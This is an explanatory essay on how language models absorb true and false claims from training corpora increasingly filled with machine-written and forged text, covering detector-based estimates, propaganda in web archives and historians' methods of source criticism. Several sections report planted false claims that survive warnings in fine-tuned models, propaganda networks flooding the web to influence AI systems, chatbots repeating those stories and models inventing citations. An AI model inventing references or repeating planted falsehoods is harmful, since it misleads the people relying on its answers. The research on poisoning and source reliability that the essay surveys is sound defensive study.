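# How language models can learn to weigh unreliable sources when much of their training data is fabricated

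## What does it mean for a model to learn from fabricated text?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns nearly all its information about the world from a corpus, a collection of documents that can run to hundreds of billions of words, most of them from the web. Some of those documents are now the output of earlier models, and some are forgeries that people put online to deceive. How a model can still learn accurate information from this mixture is a question for machine learning, statistics, philosophy and the study of historical evidence.

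"Fabricated text" covers both synthetic text, which a model wrote, and forged text, which someone made to deceive readers about its origin or content. Fabricated text can contain true claims, and a machine-written summary of a court ruling, for example, can be entirely accurate.

### How a model takes facts from a corpus

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns the tokens into lists of numbers, passes these through a long chain of computations and outputs a probability for every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a model that receives the words "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the software compares the model's probabilities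 with the token that came next in the document. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computations, to make that token slightly more probable next time.

The loss is the quantity that these adjustments reduce. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors that begin in pretraining, gives the standard form. For a document x and weights θ it is

loss(x) = −Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

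averaged over the corpus. A token that the model was certain of costs nothing, and a token to which it gave a 1% chance costs about 4.6. The formula refers only to what the documents contain. Suppose that 100 documents include the phrase "bake the cake at", that 70 of them continue with 450°F and 30 with 350°F, and that nothing earlier in the text helps to tell them apart. If the model gives 450°F the probability p, its average loss on that token is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.7, where it comes to 0.61. A model that put 95% on 350°F, which is the correct temperature, would score 2.11, and training would push it back towards the majority error.

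Real documents do differ in what comes before the phrase. If the 70 wrong recipes share a style, a model can lower its loss by predicting 450°F after that style and 350°F elsewhere. Training therefore rewards a model for learning which kinds of document make which claims, but the model can learn this without learning which kind is right.

A model trained only to predict text might represent whether a sentence is true because doing so helps it predict. Herrmann and Levinstein offer this as a plausible hypothesis, which seems the right level of confidence. Some sceptics conclude that a system whose only task is sequence prediction cannot know anything, but Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching the goal. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product.

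In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model which fits the distribution of its training text well will make some errors even if every training document is true. The clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Researchers who attribute a model's errors to false training data therefore have to account for the errors it would have made with accurate data. Kalai and colleagues also list copying false claims from the corpus as a cause of errors, under the name "garbage in, garbage out", but don't analyze it formally.

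The 70/30 recipe is also an idealisation. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing facts back to training documents, includes tests of a small model every 20,000 training steps. The model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training, and how often a fact appeared did not by itself determine whether the model learned or forgot it.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller, chosen set of text or on people's ratings of its answers. Kalai and colleagues note that fine-tuning reduces some of the errors that models copy from their pretraining data, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It presumably does less about falsehoods that the raters would not notice.

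### Text in the weights and text in the prompt

According to *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a pretrained model can hold new information either in its weights, through fine-tuning, or in its context, meaning the prompt it is working from. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of reading in context can be mathematically equal to that of a small change to the weights. But the stored weights don't change, so the next conversation starts afresh.

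The same sentences can have different effects in training data and in a prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned a Gemini model on sentences in which certain names always came before the description, then gave it the description and asked for the name. It scored close to zero, worse than guessing, because it tended to answer with names that had followed descriptions during training. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model scored nearly perfectly. The gap between fine-tuning and prompting shrank when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of made-up knowledge.

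A model can compare a suspicious document in its prompt with other documents and with whatever the prompt says about the document's source. If the model instead learned the document's content during training, that content is in its weights, and the model has no separate document to inspect.

Most of the evidence about a text's origin is already lost by that point. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents one pretraining run in unusual detail. Its corpus held about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. The software drew documents in a pseudorandom order, joined them with a separator and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. A correction can therefore reach the model before the article it corrects. The developers also kept the near-duplicates between two of their web collections, so one story can appear twice and look like two independent reports.

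Web addresses usually disappear as well. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) treats documents without any such information as the standard case, and tests the effect of adding the site's name at the start. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text, notes that an address reveals the country and outlet, which are lost when a corpus becomes plain text. Keeping them helped modestly in its experiments.

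### Authorship, authenticity and truth

Three questions about a document are easy to confuse: who or what wrote it, whether its stated origin is genuine, and whether its claims are true. Four cases show how these questions differ.

Someone might publish a model's accurate summary of a medical trial with a note that a model wrote it. In a genuine travel book, a human author may repeat in good faith the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

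Language models can invent citations. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of responses, the models named a paper that did not appear in any index. The figure was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026. Some invented references are published. An earlier audit by the same group found a surgical paper in which 18 of the 30 references were invented.

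Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked the references of 2.5 million papers and subtracted the rate of unmatched references from before chatbots became widespread. They estimate that 146,932 invented citations entered four large collections in 2025, scattered thinly across papers that otherwise looked legitimate. When the team compared a set of preprints with their published journal versions, 85.3% of the invented citations were still there. The people who wrote such a paper may not have meant to deceive anyone, and its findings may be sound.

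Forged text is made to deceive. In September 2026 The New Voice of Ukraine (2026), a news outlet, found a copy of its website online. The copy had the outlet's branding, contact details and genuine articles as they stood on September 23, plus one article the newsroom had never published, about an anti-corruption raid. A month later Shandra (2026), in *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine*, reported a similar clone of another outlet. The clone carried a story blaming Ukraine for a Russian strike on the city of Kramatorsk.

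| Text | Who or what wrote it? | Is its stated origin genuine? | Are its claims true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled summary of a trial | A model | Yes | Yes |
| Travel book with an honest mistake | A person | Yes | Not the one about the Wall |
| Paper with an invented citation | People, with a model's help | Yes, but the cited work does not exist | The citation is false; the rest may be true |
| Planted article on a cloned news site | Unknown | No | No, according to the outlet |

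A detector of machine-written text would discard the accurate summary and keep the travel book. It would also discard many recent biomedical papers. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of those published at the end of 2025 showed signs of a language model's help.

Looking up references in an index catches papers that do not exist, but a search by title misses incorrect author lists. Topaz and colleagues found that when models cited a real paper with a working identifier, they listed its authors correctly only 51.7% of the time. Neither check would detect the planted article if a person wrote it and it cited no papers.

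The New Voice of Ukraine advises readers to check the domain, which exposes the clone. A model can't follow that advice if web addresses have been removed from its corpus, and checking the domain doesn't help with the Great Wall example. Blocking the cloned site would remove many true stories along with one false one, though in this case the originals exist elsewhere. Checking every claim would in principle work for all four texts, but it requires someone who already knows the answers.

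Falsehoods also differ in how well they agree with one another. The models that Topaz and colleagues tested rarely repeated invented references already in print and generally made up new ones. Errors of this kind are spread across many different false claims. But when several sites repeat a planted story in the same form, a system that learns from frequency can treat it as a well-attested fact.

### What counts as a model's belief

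Whether fabricated text has misled a model depends on what the model ends up believing, and philosophers disagree about whether the word "belief" applies to models at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that an internal state can carry information, or even represent something, without being a belief. Experimenters can use a less demanding definition, in which a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true when it answers, reasons and acts. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model has inner experience.

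There is decent evidence that attributing beliefs to models helps predict their behavior. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 different questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, in each of three fields. In one field, the models judged whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its responses and used that number to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, while weaker models were much less predictable. They also found that the inferred belief shifts as a model reasons, so a belief that appears in one conversation may not be one the underlying model holds.

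The simplest way to test whether a model believes a claim is to ask it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a definition on which a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms the claim, or something equivalent, when asked directly. A model could pass this test by parroting, so Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, also look at related tasks. For example, they check whether a model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F uses that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. A model's actions don't always match its answers. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found that the models they tested could say which of several sources were more trustworthy but still copied claims from the worst ones.

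Another kind of test examines the model's internal activity. A probe is a small separate program that learns to tell true sentences from false ones using some of the numbers inside the model as it processes them. Researchers then apply the probe to the claim they are testing. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a probe may detect some other property that correlates with truth, and they require, among other things, that the model use the representation the probe detects to produce its output. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe that separates planted claims from ordinary knowledge may be responding to quirks of the training text, in which case the separation would not show that the model disbelieves the planted claims.

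The tests can also give conflicting results. One of their models used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, then identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say whether that model believed the law, and the question probably doesn't have a plain yes-or-no answer.

### Judging sources with knowledge from the same sources

To decide how far to trust a source, a model needs to know how often the source is right, which requires true answers to compare with the source's claims. In pretraining, those answers come from other documents in the same corpus, whose reliability is just as uncertain, and better measurement will not remove this difficulty. If two groups of documents are each internally consistent but contradict each other at every point, the text fits the hypothesis that the first group is accurate and the second is false exactly as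 well as it fits the reverse.

Telling a model to think harder may not help, because it reasons with what it has learned. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on false claims, then warned them that they had just learned something false. Most of the claims survived the warning, and in debate the models defended them with other details from the same planted story. Claims that contradicted basic science held up less well, which suggests that a model can still reject some false claims, because most conflict with something else in the corpus.

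People face a version of the same problem, but they can look for evidence beyond the documents. The New Voice of Ukraine could recognise the planted article as a forgery because the newsroom knew what it had published. A model in pretraining has only the documents, the ways in which they agree and conflict, and whatever outside knowledge its developers use to select them.

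## How much of the text available for training is fabricated?

Most estimates of machine-written text online start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has archived public web pages since 2008 and releases a new snapshot about once a month. Many developers take pretraining text from the same archive, so its contents are a rough guide to what models train on. Forged text is much harder to count, and the evidence for it comes from audits of a few propaganda operations that researchers already knew about.

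### Machine-written pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of the pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022, rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and rose by 8.1 points a year after that.

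The category is wider than synthetic text because it includes articles that a person wrote and a model polished. But it leaves out most social media, since the team only counted crawlable pages with at least 500 characters of main text.

The 24% is not a raw count. A detector, a program that judges from the wording whether a model was involved, wrongly flags some human text and misses some machine text. Let p be the true share of machine-written pages, s the fraction of those pages that the detector flags, and f the fraction of human pages that it flags by mistake. Then

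share flagged = p·s + (1 − p)·f

and therefore

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

To measure the false-alarm rate f, Visokay and colleagues treated every page in the 30 snapshots from before January 2022 as human-written. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages. To measure the detection rate s, they used text known to come from models, and the detector flagged roughly 72% of the fully machine-written English. With these values, the estimated true share of machine-written pages is about 23% if a detector flags 20% of pages, and below 1% if it flags 5%. In the team's own model, error rates also differ by language, the false-alarm rate depends on page length and type of site, and both kinds of error can shift once after 2021.

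Their 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks too narrow because it assumes that the error rates shifted only once. Without any shift the estimate is 27.7%, though that version fits the data much worse. In a small pilot, the team let the false-alarm rate drift from snapshot to snapshot, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The data were not enough to distinguish the pilot's two versions. A rise in flagged pages can mean more machine-written text, or it can mean that human text has become more likely to trigger the detector, for instance because people have picked up phrases from chatbots. A second detector should help to separate these explanations, but the one the team used did little better than chance on web pages. The share is probably roughly a quarter, with more uncertainty on the low side than the interval suggests.

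Machine-written text is more common on less prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that is high when other high-scoring domains link to a site. In the top tier, about 900 domains that include the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the lowest tier, which includes small businesses, clubs and personal sites, the share was 27.5%. The gap barely changed when the team compared pages of the same language, length and domain type. The two lowest tiers hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

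The estimated share of machine text also varies by language, at 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The non-English figure is less certain, ranging from 13% to 18% across the team's main alternative models, because their detector caught only about 36% of known machine text in other languages. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

### Why other estimates run from 10% to 50%

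Much of the disagreement between studies comes from whether they count all pages or only new ones. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of a random sample of English pages from July 2026, and on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes in its methodology that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset.

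Two studies of new material found similar or higher shares. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined English pages as they were when the Internet Archive first saved them, and classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing firm Graphite, covered only English articles with a publication date. Averaging three commercial detectors, it found that about 50% were mainly AI-generated, a share that had been flat since early 2025.

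The share can stay flat among new articles while rising among all pages, because each snapshot contains more material from after 2022. It is less clear why the rise would speed up. The extra growth may come from pages other than articles, such as product descriptions, but neither team tested this.

The hardest discrepancy to explain is between Visokay and colleagues' 33% for English pages and Bestvater and colleagues' 10%. Both teams used the same archive and the same open detector, one month apart. Correcting Bestvater and colleagues' raw counts would probably not close the gap. At their setting, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With that value for f, and 72% for s, the formula turns 10% into about 13%. How the teams prepared the text seems to matter more. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped short pages, while Bestvater and colleagues gave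 the detector the whole body text of every page. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13 to 19% of English pages without those steps. They describe this range as bracketing the 10% figure, but all of it is higher, so part of the difference remains unexplained.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites, using 15 pages from each, and found that models had written most of the prose on 20.9% of English sites archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The figure excludes sites whose owners wrote the text and had a model polish it. The paper regards the figure as a lower bound because the inexpensive detector it used misses text from the newest models.

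| Study | What it counts | Languages | Corrected for detector error? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | All | Yes | 24% (English only: 33%) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages, July 2026 | English | No | 10% (dated after ChatGPT's release: 35%) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | English | No | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, early 2026 | English | No, but averages three detectors | 50% |
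| He and Govindan | Whole sites, January to July 2026 | English | No, a lower bound | 20.9% |

### Propaganda in the archive

None of these studies measured how much text is fabricated. Propagandists may write by hand, and most owners of machine-written sites are presumably trying to sell something rather than spread falsehoods.

*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched the Common Crawl web archive for the output of known influence operations, including the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site makes itself easy to crawl by providing a sitemap, a machine-readable list of its pages.

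A single snapshot contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 pages had been in one snapshot, they would have made up only one in 50,000. But they could still be a large share of everything written about an obscure claim. Experiments also suggest that a small number of planted documents can sometimes change a model's behavior.

Text can be in the archive without any model having trained on it. To test whether a model had, DFRLab gave the opening sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, and checked whether it continued with the original wording. The model had only been pretrained and had no web search, so an accurate continuation of a long and specific text must come from its weights. Its training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed, so the researchers tested older material.

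A language model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. RT published it under its own name, so the stated source was genuine, although the central claim was false.

The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that being in the archive does not guarantee being in the training data. That is true, and Meta does filter its data, but the failed test is weak evidence for it. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so Llama could have trained on each of those pages once without being able to recite them. The RT result shows that the text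 was in the corpus in some form, but not that the model believes the claim, which would require the kinds of test that Slocum and colleagues used.

Incidental details of web design also affected what Common Crawl captured. Many sites in Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run. The archived copies that DFRLab checked did not contain the articles. Press releases on the same sites were in plain HTML, and the model could reproduce one almost exactly.

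### The dispute over chatbots and the Pravda network

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published a much-cited audit that tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the Pravda network had spread. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of the report, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%. NewsGuard presented this as evidence of "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web so that AI systems will pick up their claims.

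Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a far lower rate a month later. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and about two-thirds of those 21 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the sample covers only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, it is weak evidence for a general rate.

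The prompts differed in ways that could account for much of the gap. NewsGuard used three styles: an innocent question, a leading question that assumes the story is true, and a request written as if by someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told DW, the German broadcaster, that the third style is by design more likely to produce falsehoods, though the other two also produced some. Alyukov and colleagues adapted five prompts from NewsGuard, wrote three about broad claims that the press had widely debunked, and wrote five about very specific claims found in Pravda stories. Ten of their 13 prompts were narrow, so easier topics probably don't explain the whole gap.

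Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard published neither its full prompts nor its rules for classifying answers, and that it counted some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard reported debunks separately, but without the classification rules, outsiders can't check how it sorted borderline cases.

NewsGuard also varies how it groups its results. *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (NewsGuard, 2025), which covers May of that year, reports that the chatbots "failed to counter" Pravda claims 24% of the time, including non-responses. The matching figure for March is 52%, not 33%, so the improvement appears larger than comparing 24% with 33% would suggest, if the two sets of claims were equally hard.

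Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds mostly poor sources and uses them. In their data, 34 answers cited a Pravda site, almost all in response to narrow prompts that closely matched Pravda stories. Only four of those answers used the site to support a false claim. They argue that if grooming worked, such citations would appear across all kinds of prompts.

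That last step is not convincing. A flood of propaganda should have the most effect where it has the least competition, so deliberate flooding and data voids predict much the same pattern. The paper concedes that a campaign could target voids but doubts that this one does, because the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Either way, a false claim has a better chance where nobody has published a good account of the facts.

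Neither audit provides much evidence about training. The chatbots in Alyukov and colleagues' study could search the web, so an answer that links to a Pravda page most likely draws on a page the chatbot had just found. A developer can keep such pages out of the context by blocking the domain, but text in the weights is harder to remove. Fine-tuning already reduces some of the errors that models copy from pretraining, so DFRLab's description of full retraining as the only fix is probably too strong. The RT article is the clearest evidence here of propaganda in the weights, and it concerns a model whose training data ended in 2023.

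### Synthetic text that developers add on purpose

A corpus can also contain synthetic text that never appeared on the web. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 36-trillion-token corpus for which the company used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code. In January 2026 the start-up Arcee AI disclosed that preparing the 17-trillion-token corpus for its Trinity Large model had involved generating more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. That is nearly half the size of the corpus and about twice the share that Visokay and colleagues found on the web.

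Much of this text rewords human documents. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model describes using a model to rewrite factual passages in different styles, with an automatic check that each version kept the original meaning. In a trial, a model trained once on ten rewordings answered 28.9% of factual test questions correctly, compared with 23.8% after ten passes over the original text. The check compares each rewording only with its source, so an error in the original can be repeated in ten different wordings, which a model could mistake for independent reports.

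### From pages to tokens to false claims

A page count gives every page the same weight, while training loss is an average over tokens, so long pages matter more. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2% of pages with 300 or more words contain AI text, compared with 16.7% of medium-length pages and 15.2% of short ones. Suppose that the three groups average 900, 225 and 100 words. The long pages then supply 86% of the words, and weighting by length raises the overall share from 24% to 28%. (This counts every word on a flagged page as machine-written, and it assumes that the detector works equally well at all lengths, which the team could not confirm.)

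Other choices can lower the share. Developers often combine snapshots from many years, and a corpus with half its text from before 2022 and half from August 2026 would have a share of about 12%. They also remove duplicates and pages that look like poor prose. When He and Govindan applied such filters to recent Common Crawl pages, only 20.7% remained. Adding books, code and the developer's own synthetic text changes the mixture further. Nobody can calculate the share of machine-written tokens in a particular model's corpus from the web figures alone.

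Machine-written text can be accurate, so the share of false claims has to be measured separately. Dolezal and colleagues estimated the rate of false statements in 33 monthly samples of new websites and compared it with the amount of AI text in each month. They found no significant relationship, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.19). With so few months, a correlation would have to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so they could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Three-quarters of the American adults they surveyed thought that errors had become more common as AI text spread.

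## How do historians decide which documents to trust?

Historians have worked for centuries on a version of the problem language models face in deciding which sources to believe. Most of what historians know about the past comes from documents, and many of those documents are forgeries, hearsay or bad copies. In 1824 the German historian Leopold von Ranke published, alongside his first book, a separate volume criticising his sources. He argued, for example, that the Florentine historian Guicciardini had taken much of his account from other people's books. Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos turned this practice into a manual for French students in 1898. The medievalist Marc Bloch explained the reasoning behind the rules in *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, which he left unfinished at his death in 1944.

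Historians begin with external criticism, which establishes who made a document, when and where they made it, and how it reached us. They then use internal criticism to assess what the author could have known, what the author wanted readers to think, and whether the text is consistent with itself and with its period. They compare documents with one another only after these two steps, and they treat agreement as confirmation only when the witnesses were independent.

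External criticism does not settle whether a document's contents are true. Langlois and Seignobos complained that the word "authentic" is misleading because it refers only to a document's origin but makes readers reluctant to doubt its contents. Bloch gives the example of Julius Caesar, who wrote his war commentaries himself but knowingly distorted and omitted a great deal in them. Bloch also describes some medieval forgers who made false charters only to replace genuine ones that had gone missing, and kept the same terms.

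### Who made the document, and when

Some of the tests are simple comparisons of dates. Saint Bonaventura was born in 1221, so a poem that survives in an eleventh-century manuscript can't be his, whatever name a later scribe put on it. Other tests depend on knowing what genuine documents of the time look like. Diplomatics is the study of the forms that official documents follow, such as their opening formulas, their way of giving the date and their handwriting. (The name comes from "diploma", originally a folded piece of writing material, and has nothing to do with diplomacy.)

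The discipline began with a dispute over the charters that monasteries held from the Merovingians, an early dynasty of Frankish kings. The Jesuit scholar Daniel Papebroch had come to regard them all as false. In 1681 the Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon replied with a treatise that conceded that some were forgeries and explained how to tell them from the genuine ones. His method depends on having other material to compare a document with. Bloch points out that if a single object survived from a lost civilisation, with nothing to compare it to, nobody could date it or decide whether it was genuine.

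The most famous success of this kind of criticism came before Mabillon, in 1440, when the scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery. In this supposed fourth-century decree, the emperor Constantine gives Pope Sylvester I authority over Rome and the western part of the empire. Popes had used it for centuries to support their claims to political power. The decree mentions "satraps", a Persian title that a Roman decree would not have used. It lists Constantinople among the great bishoprics, though Constantine had not yet founded the city at the supposed date. Valla also argued that the Latin was too crude for the emperor's secretaries, and that no coin or contemporary historian recorded such a large transfer of power. Historians now generally date the text to the eighth century or a little later.

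Anachronisms are good evidence of forgery because forgers can only avoid the ones they know about. Someone writing in the eighth century had no reason to suspect that "satrap" was wrong. The absence of anachronisms doesn't show that a text is genuine, since the forger may have been better informed. A single modern word is also weak evidence against a document that survives only in copies, because a later scribe may have added it. The reference to Constantinople is harder to explain that way. Valla had a motive to discredit the document, since he worked for the king of Aragon, who was in conflict with the pope at the time. But anyone who knows Latin and the date of the city can check his argument without trusting him.

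The Hitler Diaries show how comparing documents can go wrong. In April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had acquired some 60 volumes of Hitler's private diaries, for which it had paid about nine million marks. Handwriting experts had already compared a page from the diaries with other documents thought to be in Hitler's hand and judged it genuine. But *Stern*'s own reporter, Gerd Heidemann, had supplied comparison documents from his collection, and Konrad Kujau, who forged the diaries, had written those as well. One expert, Ordway Hilton, correctly reported that there was no question that the same person had written the documents he compared, but that person was Kujau.

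Within two weeks of the announcement, tests of the materials showed that the diaries were forged. West German government laboratories found polyester in the bindings and a whitening agent in the paper that manufacturers had not used until the 1950s. The handwriting comparison had failed because the trusted set, the samples thought to be certainly Hitler's, included forgeries by Kujau. The chemists had an independent standard, since Kujau had no influence over when manufacturers began using the whitener.

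Checking the volumes' provenance might have raised suspicions earlier. Heidemann believed that they came from a plane that had crashed near Dresden in April 1945, but *Stern* kept its supplier secret, so outsiders could not check the chain of owners. Being stored in a respectable archive does not guarantee that a document is genuine either. In antiquity and the Middle Ages, people trusted documents because they were kept in a temple or archive, which encouraged forgers to deposit their work there. In 2005, forged papers about the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler turned up among genuine files in the British National Archives. People who clone news sites use the same trick when they surround a false article with real ones.

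### What the author knew and wanted

In internal criticism, historians judge one statement at a time. Langlois and Seignobos insisted on this because readers tend to sort authors into good and bad and then accept everything from the good ones. Bloch held that testimony can be good or bad but that there are no good witnesses. He would trust a doctor's description of a patient more readily than the same doctor's description of the bedroom furniture, which the doctor had probably only glanced at.

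Historians ask how the author of each statement could have known it. A general's account of a battle mostly repeats what his officers told him, and a memoir written decades later depends on memory. If the author could have had no information about a fact, Langlois and Seignobos treat the statement as worthless. They also distrust accounts that follow a set form too closely, because people often describe a ceremony from the printed programme. Historians also consider motive, because authors lie for money, for their party, out of vanity, or to tell a more interesting story.

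Historians can trust some statements more than they trust the author. One kind is a claim that damages the author's own interests, if the historian knows what those interests were. Another is incidental detail, because a liar still has to set the story among real places and customs and has no reason to misrepresent them.

Fluent, detailed writing doesn't make a document more trustworthy. Langlois and Seignobos thought the "accent of sincerity" readers think they hear is an illusion, since a practised liar may sound more convinced than an honest person with doubts. They add that precise detail is evidence of the author's imagination or nerve as much as of accuracy. Their advice is at least as useful now that a model can produce precise detail on any subject.

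Bloch's example is Baron Marbot, an officer of Napoleon's whose memoirs describe how he crossed the flooded Danube by boat on the night of 7 May 1809 and captured some Austrian soldiers. The armies' own orders and reports place the Austrian corps on the other bank that night. Napoleon's letters show that the flood had not begun by 8 May. When Marbot applied for promotion on 30 June, he listed his achievements without mentioning this one. Bloch rejects the story, because accepting it would mean believing that both armies had misrecorded their positions and that Marbot, a notorious boaster, had left a real feat out of his application. He also mocks scholars who look for a middle position between contradictory accounts, comparing them to a schoolchild who answers 6 after hearing one neighbour whisper 4 and another whisper 8.

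### Why shared errors reveal copying

Before they can count witnesses, historians have to find out who copied whom. The technique comes from textual criticism, the reconstruction of lost originals from surviving manuscripts. Suppose that an original chronicle is lost and that four copies give this sentence:

| Copy | Text |
|---|---|
| A | On Tuesday the duke crossed the river with forty horsemen, in four companies of ten. |
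| B | On Tuesday the duke crossed the river with fourteen horsemen, in four companies of ten. |
| C | On Thursday the duke crossed the river with fourteen horsemen, in four companies of ten. |
| D | On Tuesday the duke crossed the bridge with forty horsemen, in four companies of ten. |

Four companies of ten make forty, so "fourteen" is a mistake. The scribes of B and C are unlikely to have made it separately, so either one copy derives from the other or both derive from a lost copy that contained it. A and D agree on "forty", but that isn't evidence that they are connected, because any careful scribe would have reproduced the correct number.

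The probabilities make the difference clear. Suppose that a scribe copies a given word correctly 99% of the time and makes one particular mistake 0.1% of the time. Two scribes who work separately from the original will both have the right word about 98% of the time, and the figure is the same if the second scribe copies from the first. They will share that particular mistake about once in a million cases if they work separately, but about once in a thousand if one copies the other. Agreement on the correct word therefore does nothing to distinguish the two situations, while the shared mistake favours copying by a factor of nearly a thousand. (Statisticians have built tests for copying between databases on the same idea.)

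Once historians have a family tree, they can use it to settle other disagreements. A and B belong to different branches and both have "Tuesday", so the original probably did too, and "Thursday" is C's own mistake. Counting copies would be much less reliable. If ten more scribes had copied C, copies with "fourteen" would outnumber the others twelve to two, although the evidence about the original would be the same. Age doesn't decide the matter either. Langlois and Seignobos would prefer a sixteenth-century copy of a good lost manuscript to a careless copy from the twelfth.

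The method is harder to apply when several scribes independently make the same natural slip, such as skipping from one word to the same word a line below, or when a scribe may have mixed the branches by working from two manuscripts at once. A more basic difficulty is that someone has to recognise the error, which was easy here only because of the four companies of ten. If the manuscripts disagreed about the duke's name instead, the text alone might not show which version was wrong.

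Shared errors can also expose a forged book. After the Hitler Diaries came out, archivists noticed that much of the text followed Max Domarus's published collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, and that the diaries repeated some of Domarus's mistakes. Hitler could not have copied errors from a book that appeared after his death. Invented citations could similarly reveal a common origin today, since two papers that cite the same non-existent article are unlikely to have done so independently. That origin may be a language model used to write both papers.

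### When agreement counts as confirmation

Witnesses can lose their independence without copying each other. Bloch describes what the historian Henry Charles Lea noticed about the trial of the Templars, a religious order of knights that the French king destroyed in the early fourteenth century. Templars from different houses confessed to the same blasphemies when the same inquisitor questioned them, while those from the same house gave different confessions to different inquisitors. The inquisitors were evidently dictating the answers. Comparing any two confessions would not have exposed this. Lea found it by checking whether confessions matched by house or by inquisitor. A hundred websites with different owners could agree for a similar reason if one model wrote all their text.

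Historians look for accounts that agree only in part. Two people who fought at Waterloo should agree that Napoleon lost. If they describe the battle in the same words, or pick out exactly the same details, at least one of them is copying. Langlois and Seignobos even say that agreement proves more when two accounts coincide on only a few points and otherwise differ.

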